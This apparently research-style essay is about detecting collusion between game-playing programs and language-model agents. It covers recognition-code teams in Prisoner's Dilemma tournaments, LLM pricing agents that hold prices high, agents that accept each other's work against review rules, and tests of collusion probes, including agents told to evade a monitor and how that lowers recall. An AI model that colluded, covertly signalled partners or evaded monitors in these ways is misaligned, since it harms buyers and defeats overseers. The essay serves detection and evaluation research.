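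Southampton's 60 programs could not send messages, so they recognised one another by their moves. In a press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004), team member Nick Jennings explained that they all played a known series of five to ten moves. When two of them met, one then sacrificed its own score so that the other could win. A program that met an outsider defected at once to spoil the outsider's score.

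Slany and Kienreich (2006), in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a similar team of their own, which won the main league in 2005. It consisted of one "Godfather" and 20 "Hitmen", and the two kinds of program repeated the following cycle whenever they met:

| Rounds of the cycle | Godfather | Hitman | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | Each identifies itself |
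| 2–3 | C or D | C | The Godfather signals how long this cycle will last |
| All others | D | C | The Godfather collects 5 points per round |

In the longest cycle, of 26 rounds, the Godfather earns up to 125 points and the Hitman 5. Their mutual-cooperation rate is 0. A regret test would again flag the Hitman, the victim, because it could have earned 25 more points by defecting in every round, while the Godfather could have earned only 1 more. Within a single match, the pair looks like one program exploiting a naive opponent.

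### Innocent programs that looked guilty

One league in 2005 allowed only one entry per team, to keep groups out. A program called APavlov won it, 1.2% ahead of Slany and Kienreich's entry, OmegaTitForTat. A single accomplice could have produced a margin of that size. If a good program averages about 3 points per round against 50 opponents, replacing one of them with an accomplice that lets it earn 5 raises its total by 2/150, or 1.3%.

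Slany and Kienreich therefore examined the entries with the lowest scores, since an accomplice sacrifices its own points. Two of them, TCO3 and ALT, kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected round after round, but did not do the same for tit-for-tat. TCO3's matches began like this, and ALT made the same moves against APavlov:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
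| TCO3 | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| APavlov | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| | | | | | | | | | | | | |
| TCO3 | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D |

Although this looks like a secret opening that makes TCO3 accept exploitation, Slany and Kienreich concluded that the two leading programs had set off the suspects' behaviour by accident while trying to recover from mistakes. Both suspects had also given in to OmegaTitForTat, their own program, which they knew had no collusion built in. More generally, they argued that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when very simple triggers set it off, because ordinary strategies playing to win may trigger it too.

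Slany and Kienreich do not consider a simpler explanation for the printed moves. After the first round, each of TCO3's printed moves is the opposite of its opponent's previous move. NEG, a standard program included in the tournament, follows exactly this rule, which is (0, 1, 0, 1) as a memory-one strategy. It produces a repeating four-round pattern against tit-for-tat and cooperates steadily against steady defection. OmegaTitForTat switches to steady defection when its opponent's moves look random, so it would exploit such a program without recognising it. The suspects may have followed some other rule in later rounds, but the printed moves can be explained without a trigger.

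### Is such collusion undetectable?

The case therefore supports the conclusion less strongly than it first seems to. It shows that an analyst who compares how often a program cooperates with different opponents can mistake a simple rule for collusion. Fitting a rule to the moves, as strategy-identification methods do, would have shown that neither suspect was colluding.

The argument also depends on the trigger being short and common. A program that picks each move by coin toss matches a given five-move series once in 32 games on average, and a ten-move series once in 1,024. Against 222 random opponents, a five-move code would produce about seven false matches, and a ten-move code would usually produce none. Real strategies do not move at random. Many open by cooperating, so a code needs some unusual moves to keep outsiders from matching it, and those moves also make it easier to find.

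Replaying a match adds little evidence when the programs are deterministic, because they repeat the same moves. Matches against new opponents are more useful. A large team leaves a pattern across the whole tournament, with each subordinate giving in to its teammates and defecting against everyone else. Anyone with all the match records could search for such groups, but might not be able to tell exactly which programs belong to them. Slany and Kienreich thought the winning team might have up to 112 members but were unsure whether all of them colluded, while press accounts reported 60.

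An investigator who can run the programs could also test the trigger. The Hitman's printed code contains no randomness and reacts only to its opponent's moves, so if she replays the Godfather's moves from a recorded match, the Hitman should give in again. If she changes the first move from cooperation to defection, it should defect for the rest of the game. These results would prove that a specific signal controls the Hitman's behaviour, but not what the programmer intended. If ordinary strategies often produced the same signal, the programmer could still claim coincidence.

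Two further arguments in the paper are less convincing. One is that the organisers apparently never noticed another colluding group, which Slany and Kienreich entered under the name of an invented Romanian student. But the rules allowed teams in those leagues, so the organisers had little reason to look for colluding groups.

The paper also proves that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one will print a given run of defections while the other prints a run of cooperations. The proof relies on programs that might compute for ever without printing anything, but tournament programs have to move within a reasonable time, so an organiser can find out by running them for the required number of rounds. The definition would also count an unconditional defector and an unconditional cooperator as colluders. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge this and add that formal methods alone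 cannot settle what counts as collusion.

### Agents that cooperate with everyone

Language models raise the opposite problem, false alarms, because a model that cooperates with anyone produces the same record of moves as one that is colluding. A detector that flagged unbroken cooperation would flag more than a quarter of the records in Huynh and colleagues' experiments, whether or not the agents were colluding. Higher stakes could cause more false alarms, since the models on average cooperated more as the stakes rose.

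It helps to check whether an agent treats its partner differently from strangers. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) provides such data from a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between two teams of three. All six agents ran on the same small open model, and the prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b". Agents played for themselves in one condition, while in another they also played for their team and met both teammates and opponents.

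The model Phi4 cooperated in 21% of moves without teams and 43% with them, and strongly favoured its teammates. Cogito cooperated in 50% and 55% of moves respectively, but showed the smallest difference in cooperation between teammates and opponents. An analyst who looked only at the cooperation rate would suspect Cogito before Phi4. Phi4's instructions named the teams and asked for a high group score, so the experiment shows what partiality looks like in a trace but not how often it arises unprompted.

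The comparison has to allow for how the other players behave. In the invented example below, two agents each have a partner that cooperates in 90% of rounds, while strangers cooperate in 30%. One agent plays tit-for-tat with everyone, and the other favours its partner.

| How often the agent cooperates | Tit-for-tat with everyone | Favours its partner |
|---|---|---|
| With its partner, overall | 90% | 90% |
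| With strangers, overall | 30% | 30% |
| After its partner cooperated | 100% | 95% |
| After a stranger cooperated | 100% | 30% |
| After its partner defected | 0% | 45% |
| After a stranger defected | 0% | 30% |

The two agents have identical overall rates, with a gap of 60 percentage points. Only the last four rows show that the first agent follows the same rule with every opponent. The same comparison removes the suspicion about TCO3, which cooperated more with APavlov than with tit-for-tat only because APavlov defected more. An investigator who controls the opponents can make the comparison cleaner by having a stranger play exactly the partner's moves.

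The method needs strangers for comparison, and there may be none if every seller in a market belongs to the cartel. An agent that keeps prices high with any rival would show no partiality. Partiality can also be harmless, for example if two programs that share a network connection favour each other.

### A different rival, a different price

In markets, high prices can result from market structure rather than collusion, and a seller can pass a regret audit because its prices would suit a firm with higher costs. Auditors also have to consider an agent's rivals, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that the same agent charges very different prices depending on which rivals it faces.

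The paper's theory extends the condition for grim trigger. If a rival notices a defection only with probability ρ, cooperation can last when

δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + ρ(R − P)],

which is 1/(1 + ρ) with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a rival notices only half of all defections, the required discount factor rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Both players must meet their own condition, so one impatient player is enough to end the arrangement.

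The researchers then had sellers running on a version of DeepSeek-R1 play the pricing game from Calvano and co-authors for up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs per condition. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by stating a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in its prompt. They measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, but adding sellers increases competition and lowers that price. The paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The last column uses these values instead of 1.47.

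| Sellers | Average price | Rise as reported | Rise over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
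| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Five sellers still charged about 15% more than they would in competition, even though the reported figures suggest that collusion had almost disappeared. The markup may be larger, because the paper reports the lowest of the five final prices when prices do not converge. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for their market, 2.00, which may have been easier to agree on because it is a round number.

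Suppose an auditor calibrates a detector on a pair of patient sellers and a pair of short-sighted sellers, setting the threshold halfway between the two pairs' prices, at about 1.64. The detector would miss the pair with one short-sighted seller, the pair with unequal data and the four-seller market. Yet the four sellers' prices are as far above their competitive level as the patient pair's prices are above theirs.

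Even the direction of an effect can depend on the statistic. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average and a mixed pair charged 2.00, so the patient pair colluded more as measured by price. But 2.31 is far above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the patient sellers lost many customers. If both sellers in each pair charged the average price, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the patient pair and 0.96 for the mixed pair. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, well below the competitive price, so they would be a poor baseline for competition.

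### After the reward stops

A signature can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, with pairs of agents that checked each other's work on short programs. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The logs never fitted into the messages, so the rules required agents to reject the work every time. But agents earned points for judging the work correctly, and accepting it usually earned points. An episode counted as collusive if both agents accepted.

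Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second collusive episode and resumed it under different conditions, much as Tran and Yu copied a running market. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. Except in the last row, the table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
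| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, acceptances by the remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |

Pairs of agents that had never received a reward never colluded. If an auditor used the period after the reward stopped as a baseline, she would find almost no difference from the rewarded period for two of the models and might conclude that nothing was wrong. In this game, agents need a fresh memory, not just a changed incentive, before their behaviour can serve as a baseline.

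In the last two rows, the newcomer always followed the rule after a replacement, but the remaining agent still broke it in most of its verdicts. A detector that looked for joint acceptance would report that the collusion had ended and miss the remaining agent's behaviour. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with an experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Gemini showed a similar difference, while DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, with or without an experienced agent. An auditor therefore needs to measure each agent separately as well as the pair.

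The remaining agents did not strongly favour their old partners. DeepSeek accepted the newcomer's work as readily as its former partner's, so the comparison between partners and strangers would not have flagged it for collusion. GPT-6-Luna accepted work somewhat less often than before, whether or not it was told that its partner was new.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word for this behaviour, because the agents were getting round a rule they could not satisfy. When Cahyono let them send complete logs, they rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted. In a further test, GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partner. The persistence of the behaviour also varied with the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking programs, their joint acceptances nearly ended once they were told that the reward had stopped, though this result comes from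 only five histories.

Fresh agents can be a misleading baseline in markets too. In a small pilot, Cahyono had GPT-6-Luna agents set prices in the same duopoly and counted prices as collusive if they fell between the midpoint of the competitive and monopoly levels and 20% above the monopoly level. In the three markets where collusion formed, both sellers' prices were in this range in all 30 later periods if neither seller was replaced, but in only 9 if one was. The new sellers started with prices above the monopoly level. An auditor who checked only whether prices were in the range would have concluded that replacing a seller had largely ended the collusion, when in fact it had raised prices.

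## How should a collusion detector be tested?

A detector can score almost perfectly on a benchmark without detecting collusion if the colluding and innocent cases also differ in some way that is easier to detect. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman describe three ways this can inflate a detector's score. Their study concerns committees and code reviews, not repeated games, and most of its detectors are activation probes, but the same mistakes can spoil a test of keyword probes or behavioural signatures.

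### A perfect score on NARCBench

One of the benchmarks they re-examined is NARCBench, by Rose and colleagues. In its core set, four agents form a committee, discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two agents have a secret instruction to push through a particular option, and in the other half no agent does.

Rose and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish the instructed agents from the honest ones. The probe scores each agent, and a rule then combines the four scores. One such rule takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

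The paper reports results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random colluding case above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All five rules reached 1.00 on committees from subject areas absent from the probe's training data. On the card-counting game and six other new tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews and manipulating a stock price, the rules averaged between 0.60 and 0.86. A later version of the paper adds a stricter measure, the share of colluding runs caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best rule caught only 38% in those six tasks.

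Every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed just by recognising that an agent had been told to collude, whatever the agent then decided. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that testing an agent that knows the scheme but stays out of it would help to distinguish being told to collude from deciding to, but they leave that test to later work.

### Agents who refuse

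Mohsin and Rahman added such agents. They reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios, with three to eight agents running on the open model Qwen3-14B. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted. The evidence better supported one option, and colluders had to steer the committee towards the other, the target.

| What some of the agents received | Discussions | All of them voted for the target |
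|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collude | 1,000 | 41% |
| Same instruction, plus a note that they had decided to refuse | 300 | 4% |
| Instruction to compare notes privately and judge honestly | 600 | 2% |
| A preference for the target that they could state openly | 150 | 1% |
| Nothing, but the chair publicly favoured the target on cost | 150 | – |
| Nothing | 700 | – |

Only the discussions in the first row count as collusion. The other 1,900 test whether a detector relies on a shortcut. In an early version of the benchmark, which lacked most of these groups, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, but it also flagged every "colluder" who had no partners, so it can't have been detecting coordination.

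A detector tested after the vote can score well from the votes alone, because an attempt was counted as successful if every colluder voted for the target. A rule that ignores the discussion and flags any committee with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but finds nothing before it. NARCBench scores its core runs after the vote, so its results have the same weakness. Two language models acting as judges scored 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 when they had to judge every attempt before it.

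A test should include agents who were told to collude but refused, because a detector may respond to the instruction rather than to collusion. Mohsin and Rahman retrained NARCBench's probe on their own data, following the published method, and compared its scores for colluders and refusers. The AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from the normal pattern. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

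A new probe trained on all the innocent groups caught 86% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1% and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' prompts contained a note of refusal, which the probe could have picked up. When the researchers deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less on code reviews (to 0.75) and with two larger models (to 0.77 and 0.80). The probe had never seen prompts without these parts, which may explain some of the drop.

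Another experiment avoids the note by giving every agent the same prompt and letting it choose whether to join the scheme. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers at 0.73 after the instruction was gone, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe was weak as an alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

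Probes can also respond to a collusive goal when the prompt contains no instruction to collude. The researchers trained the goal into some agents' weights, gave every agent an honest prompt, and found that a probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with a score of 0.995. The prompts could not explain this result, but the researchers concede that the probe may have responded to other traces of the training.

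In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a monitor that sees only the public discussion has little evidence, however well it interprets the messages. To estimate the limit of such monitoring, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on the labels. It caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

They treat this figure as an upper bound for text monitors, but their results contradict that. Under the same conditions, two ordinary text classifiers caught 18% and 20%, and one of the language-model judges caught 25%. The wording evidently contains information that a list of positions lacks. The silent attempts also mattered less because most of them failed, and only 19% of the successful attempts were silent.

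### What changes for NARCBench

Mohsin and Rahman ran NARCBench's code and reproduced the published score of 1.00 on the core set. But that score is no longer good evidence that a probe can distinguish an agent that colludes from one that has only been told to. When applied to the new committees before the vote, the original probe caught 7% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

The new benchmark has its own limits, because one person wrote all its scenarios and nearly all its colluders were instructed to collude. Both research teams also tested their probes on agents that improperly approved each other's work without being told to. Rose and colleagues' five rules scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50.

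A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 on the episodes that Mohsin and Rahman used, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. This result is encouraging for keyword probes but may depend on the data, since the agents in Rose and colleagues' own version of the task hardly ever put such reasoning into words.

### Labelling a repeated game

If a Prisoner's Dilemma game were labelled collusive whenever both players cooperated in at least 80% of rounds, the mutual-cooperation rate would score 1.00 as a detector by construction, which is the equivalent of reading the votes. Labels based on the collusion index would also favour this detector, though less obviously, because the index and the rate are calculated from the same moves.

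The tester needs labels from a source other than the detectors being tested. She decides who loses when both players cooperate, so she knows about the harm before the game starts. To find out whether the players would punish a defection, she can run a deviation test on a copy of the game and show the detectors only the original. She cannot use these labels to evaluate the deviation test itself.

The innocent test cases should include agents that were told to collude but play independently. These agents are hard for a keyword probe to classify, because a refusal repeats much of the request's vocabulary, but easy for a behavioural measure, because their moves look like any competitor's.

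Behavioural measures struggle to distinguish harmless reciprocators from colluders, because their moves can be identical. The false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on reciprocators' share of the innocent games in the test. Suppose a detector flags 90% of colluders, 90% of harmless reciprocators and 1% of competitors. If reciprocators make up a tenth of the innocent games, the overall false-positive rate is 9.9%. If they make up half, it is 45.5%. Separate rates for reciprocators and competitors are more informative than either overall figure.

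In a repeated game, two colluding sellers overcharge buyers a little in every round, whereas a colluding committee does its harm in one vote. A detector can fairly use those rounds as evidence, but if it first flags collusion in round 100, buyers have already faced 99 rounds of high prices. Scoring detectors on the first 10 and first 30 rounds, as well as on the whole trace, would show how early each method works. Messages may reveal a plan before the first move, while a behavioural measure needs several rounds of play.

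Checking the same game repeatedly also creates more chances for false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman therefore set their live alarm's threshold so that only 1% of innocent discussions would trigger it at any point.

### How many flags are correct?

Even a detector with good test results may be wrong most of the time if collusion is rare. If a share π of pairs collude, the share of flags that are correct is

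π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

Suppose 1% of pairs collude, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 pairs, it flags 90 of the 100 colluding pairs and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. A lower false-positive rate makes a large difference:

| False-positive rate | Colluding pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Flags that are correct |
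|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds. On code reviews, the votes-only rule had an AUROC of 0.98 but caught only 15% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, because honest reviewers also approved some faulty code.

Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many innocent cases. NARCBench's set of new tasks has at most 36 innocent cases, so a 1% rate there means no false alarms. A detector that raised none in 36 cases could still have a true rate of about 8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 innocent cases without a false alarm.

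The false-alarm rate can also change with the setting. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on committees and applied it to code reviews, then did the reverse. The actual rates were 2.5% and 4.0%, respectively. With the 90% recall above, a false-alarm rate of 4.0% instead of 1% would reduce the share of flags that are correct from 48% to 19%.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would run keyword probes and behavioural measures on the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. The design here is only a proposal.

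Two language-model agents would play 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without knowing which round is last. Some pairs would be booksellers, and others would be programs sharing a network connection. The tester would need at least these groups:

| Group | Instructions and messages | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers invited to collude | Keep prices high together; messages allowed | Whether detectors catch open collusion |
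| Sellers free to refuse | Same invitation, with an explicit choice; messages allowed | Whether a detector reacts to the invitation or the decision |
| Silent sellers | Maximise long-run profit; no messages | Whether detectors catch tacit collusion |
| Short-sighted sellers | Maximise profit in the current round; messages allowed | Whether talk about the game causes false alarms |
| Programs sharing a connection | Maximise long-run payoff; messages allowed | Whether harmless cooperation causes false alarms |

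A pair of sellers would count as colluding if, when one was forced to defect in a copy of the game, the other retaliated and the defection was unprofitable. Instructions alone would not determine the label, since some agents will refuse an invitation to collude and others will collude without one. Sellers who keep prices high whatever happens would form a separate category, because they harm buyers but do not punish defection.

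The text detectors would be a fixed word list (perhaps based on the patterns that Zeng and Rudzicz used), a classifier trained on word counts, and a language model judge. The behavioural detectors would be the mutual-cooperation rate, the collusion index, regret, and mutual information between one player's last move and the other's next one. Each set also needs a trivial baseline. In the committee study, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, the number of messages and committee size separated colluders from uninstructed agents at 0.88. If a keyword probe does no better than message length, its result is not evidence that the words matter.

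The tester would score each transcript twice, once with the moves called "cooperate" and "defect" and once with neutral letters in their place. She would also rerun some games with the neutral letters to check whether the agents play differently.

A collusion detector should be tested on models, partners and prompt wordings that were not used to choose its word lists, train its classifiers or set its thresholds. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each instruction in five versions and tested every probe on a version left out of its training data.

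The test should also include some agents that know they are being monitored. When the researchers warned all the agents and told the colluders to evade the monitor, recall fell from 87% to 55% with the threshold unchanged. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

A test with fixed pairs of agents leaves out how colluders find each other. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents recognised willing partners through clues in ordinary public discussion, and monitors often missed this even when they could see the whole conversation. A larger version of the experiment could let several sellers talk before any of them pair up.

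Every detector would get a threshold that flags 1% of a separate set of innocent games, with the same mix of groups for every detector. On 2,000 new innocent games, a detector with that false-positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms. Observing 20 would put the true rate roughly between 0.6% and 1.5%. Testing a 0.1% rate would require many more games, because 2,000 would produce only about two false alarms.

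The tester should decide in advance how large a difference in recall would matter. To estimate uncertainty, she should resample whole models and prompt wordings as well as individual games, because a hundred games between copies of one model are much less informative than a hundred between different models.

**A combined detector.** A last entry would use both the text and the moves. It could be a classifier that merges several signals into one score, like the one Ghanem proposes. Two simpler rules would flag a game if either detector does, or only if both do. Suppose a keyword probe catches 40% of colluding pairs and a behavioural measure catches 60%, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and their results are independent within the colluding and innocent groups:

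| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags if 1% of pairs collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword probe alone | 40% | 1% | 29% |
| Behavioural measure alone | 60% | 1% | 38% |
| Either one flags | 76% | 1.99% | 28% |
| Both flag | 24% | 0.01% | 96% |

The combined rules have different false-positive rates from the single detectors, so the tester would have to adjust the rules' thresholds to reach the same 1% false-positive rate before comparing recall. She should also measure the combined rates directly, because the detectors' errors are probably not independent. For example, two programs that write "let's both hold back" and then do so could trigger both detectors without harming anyone.
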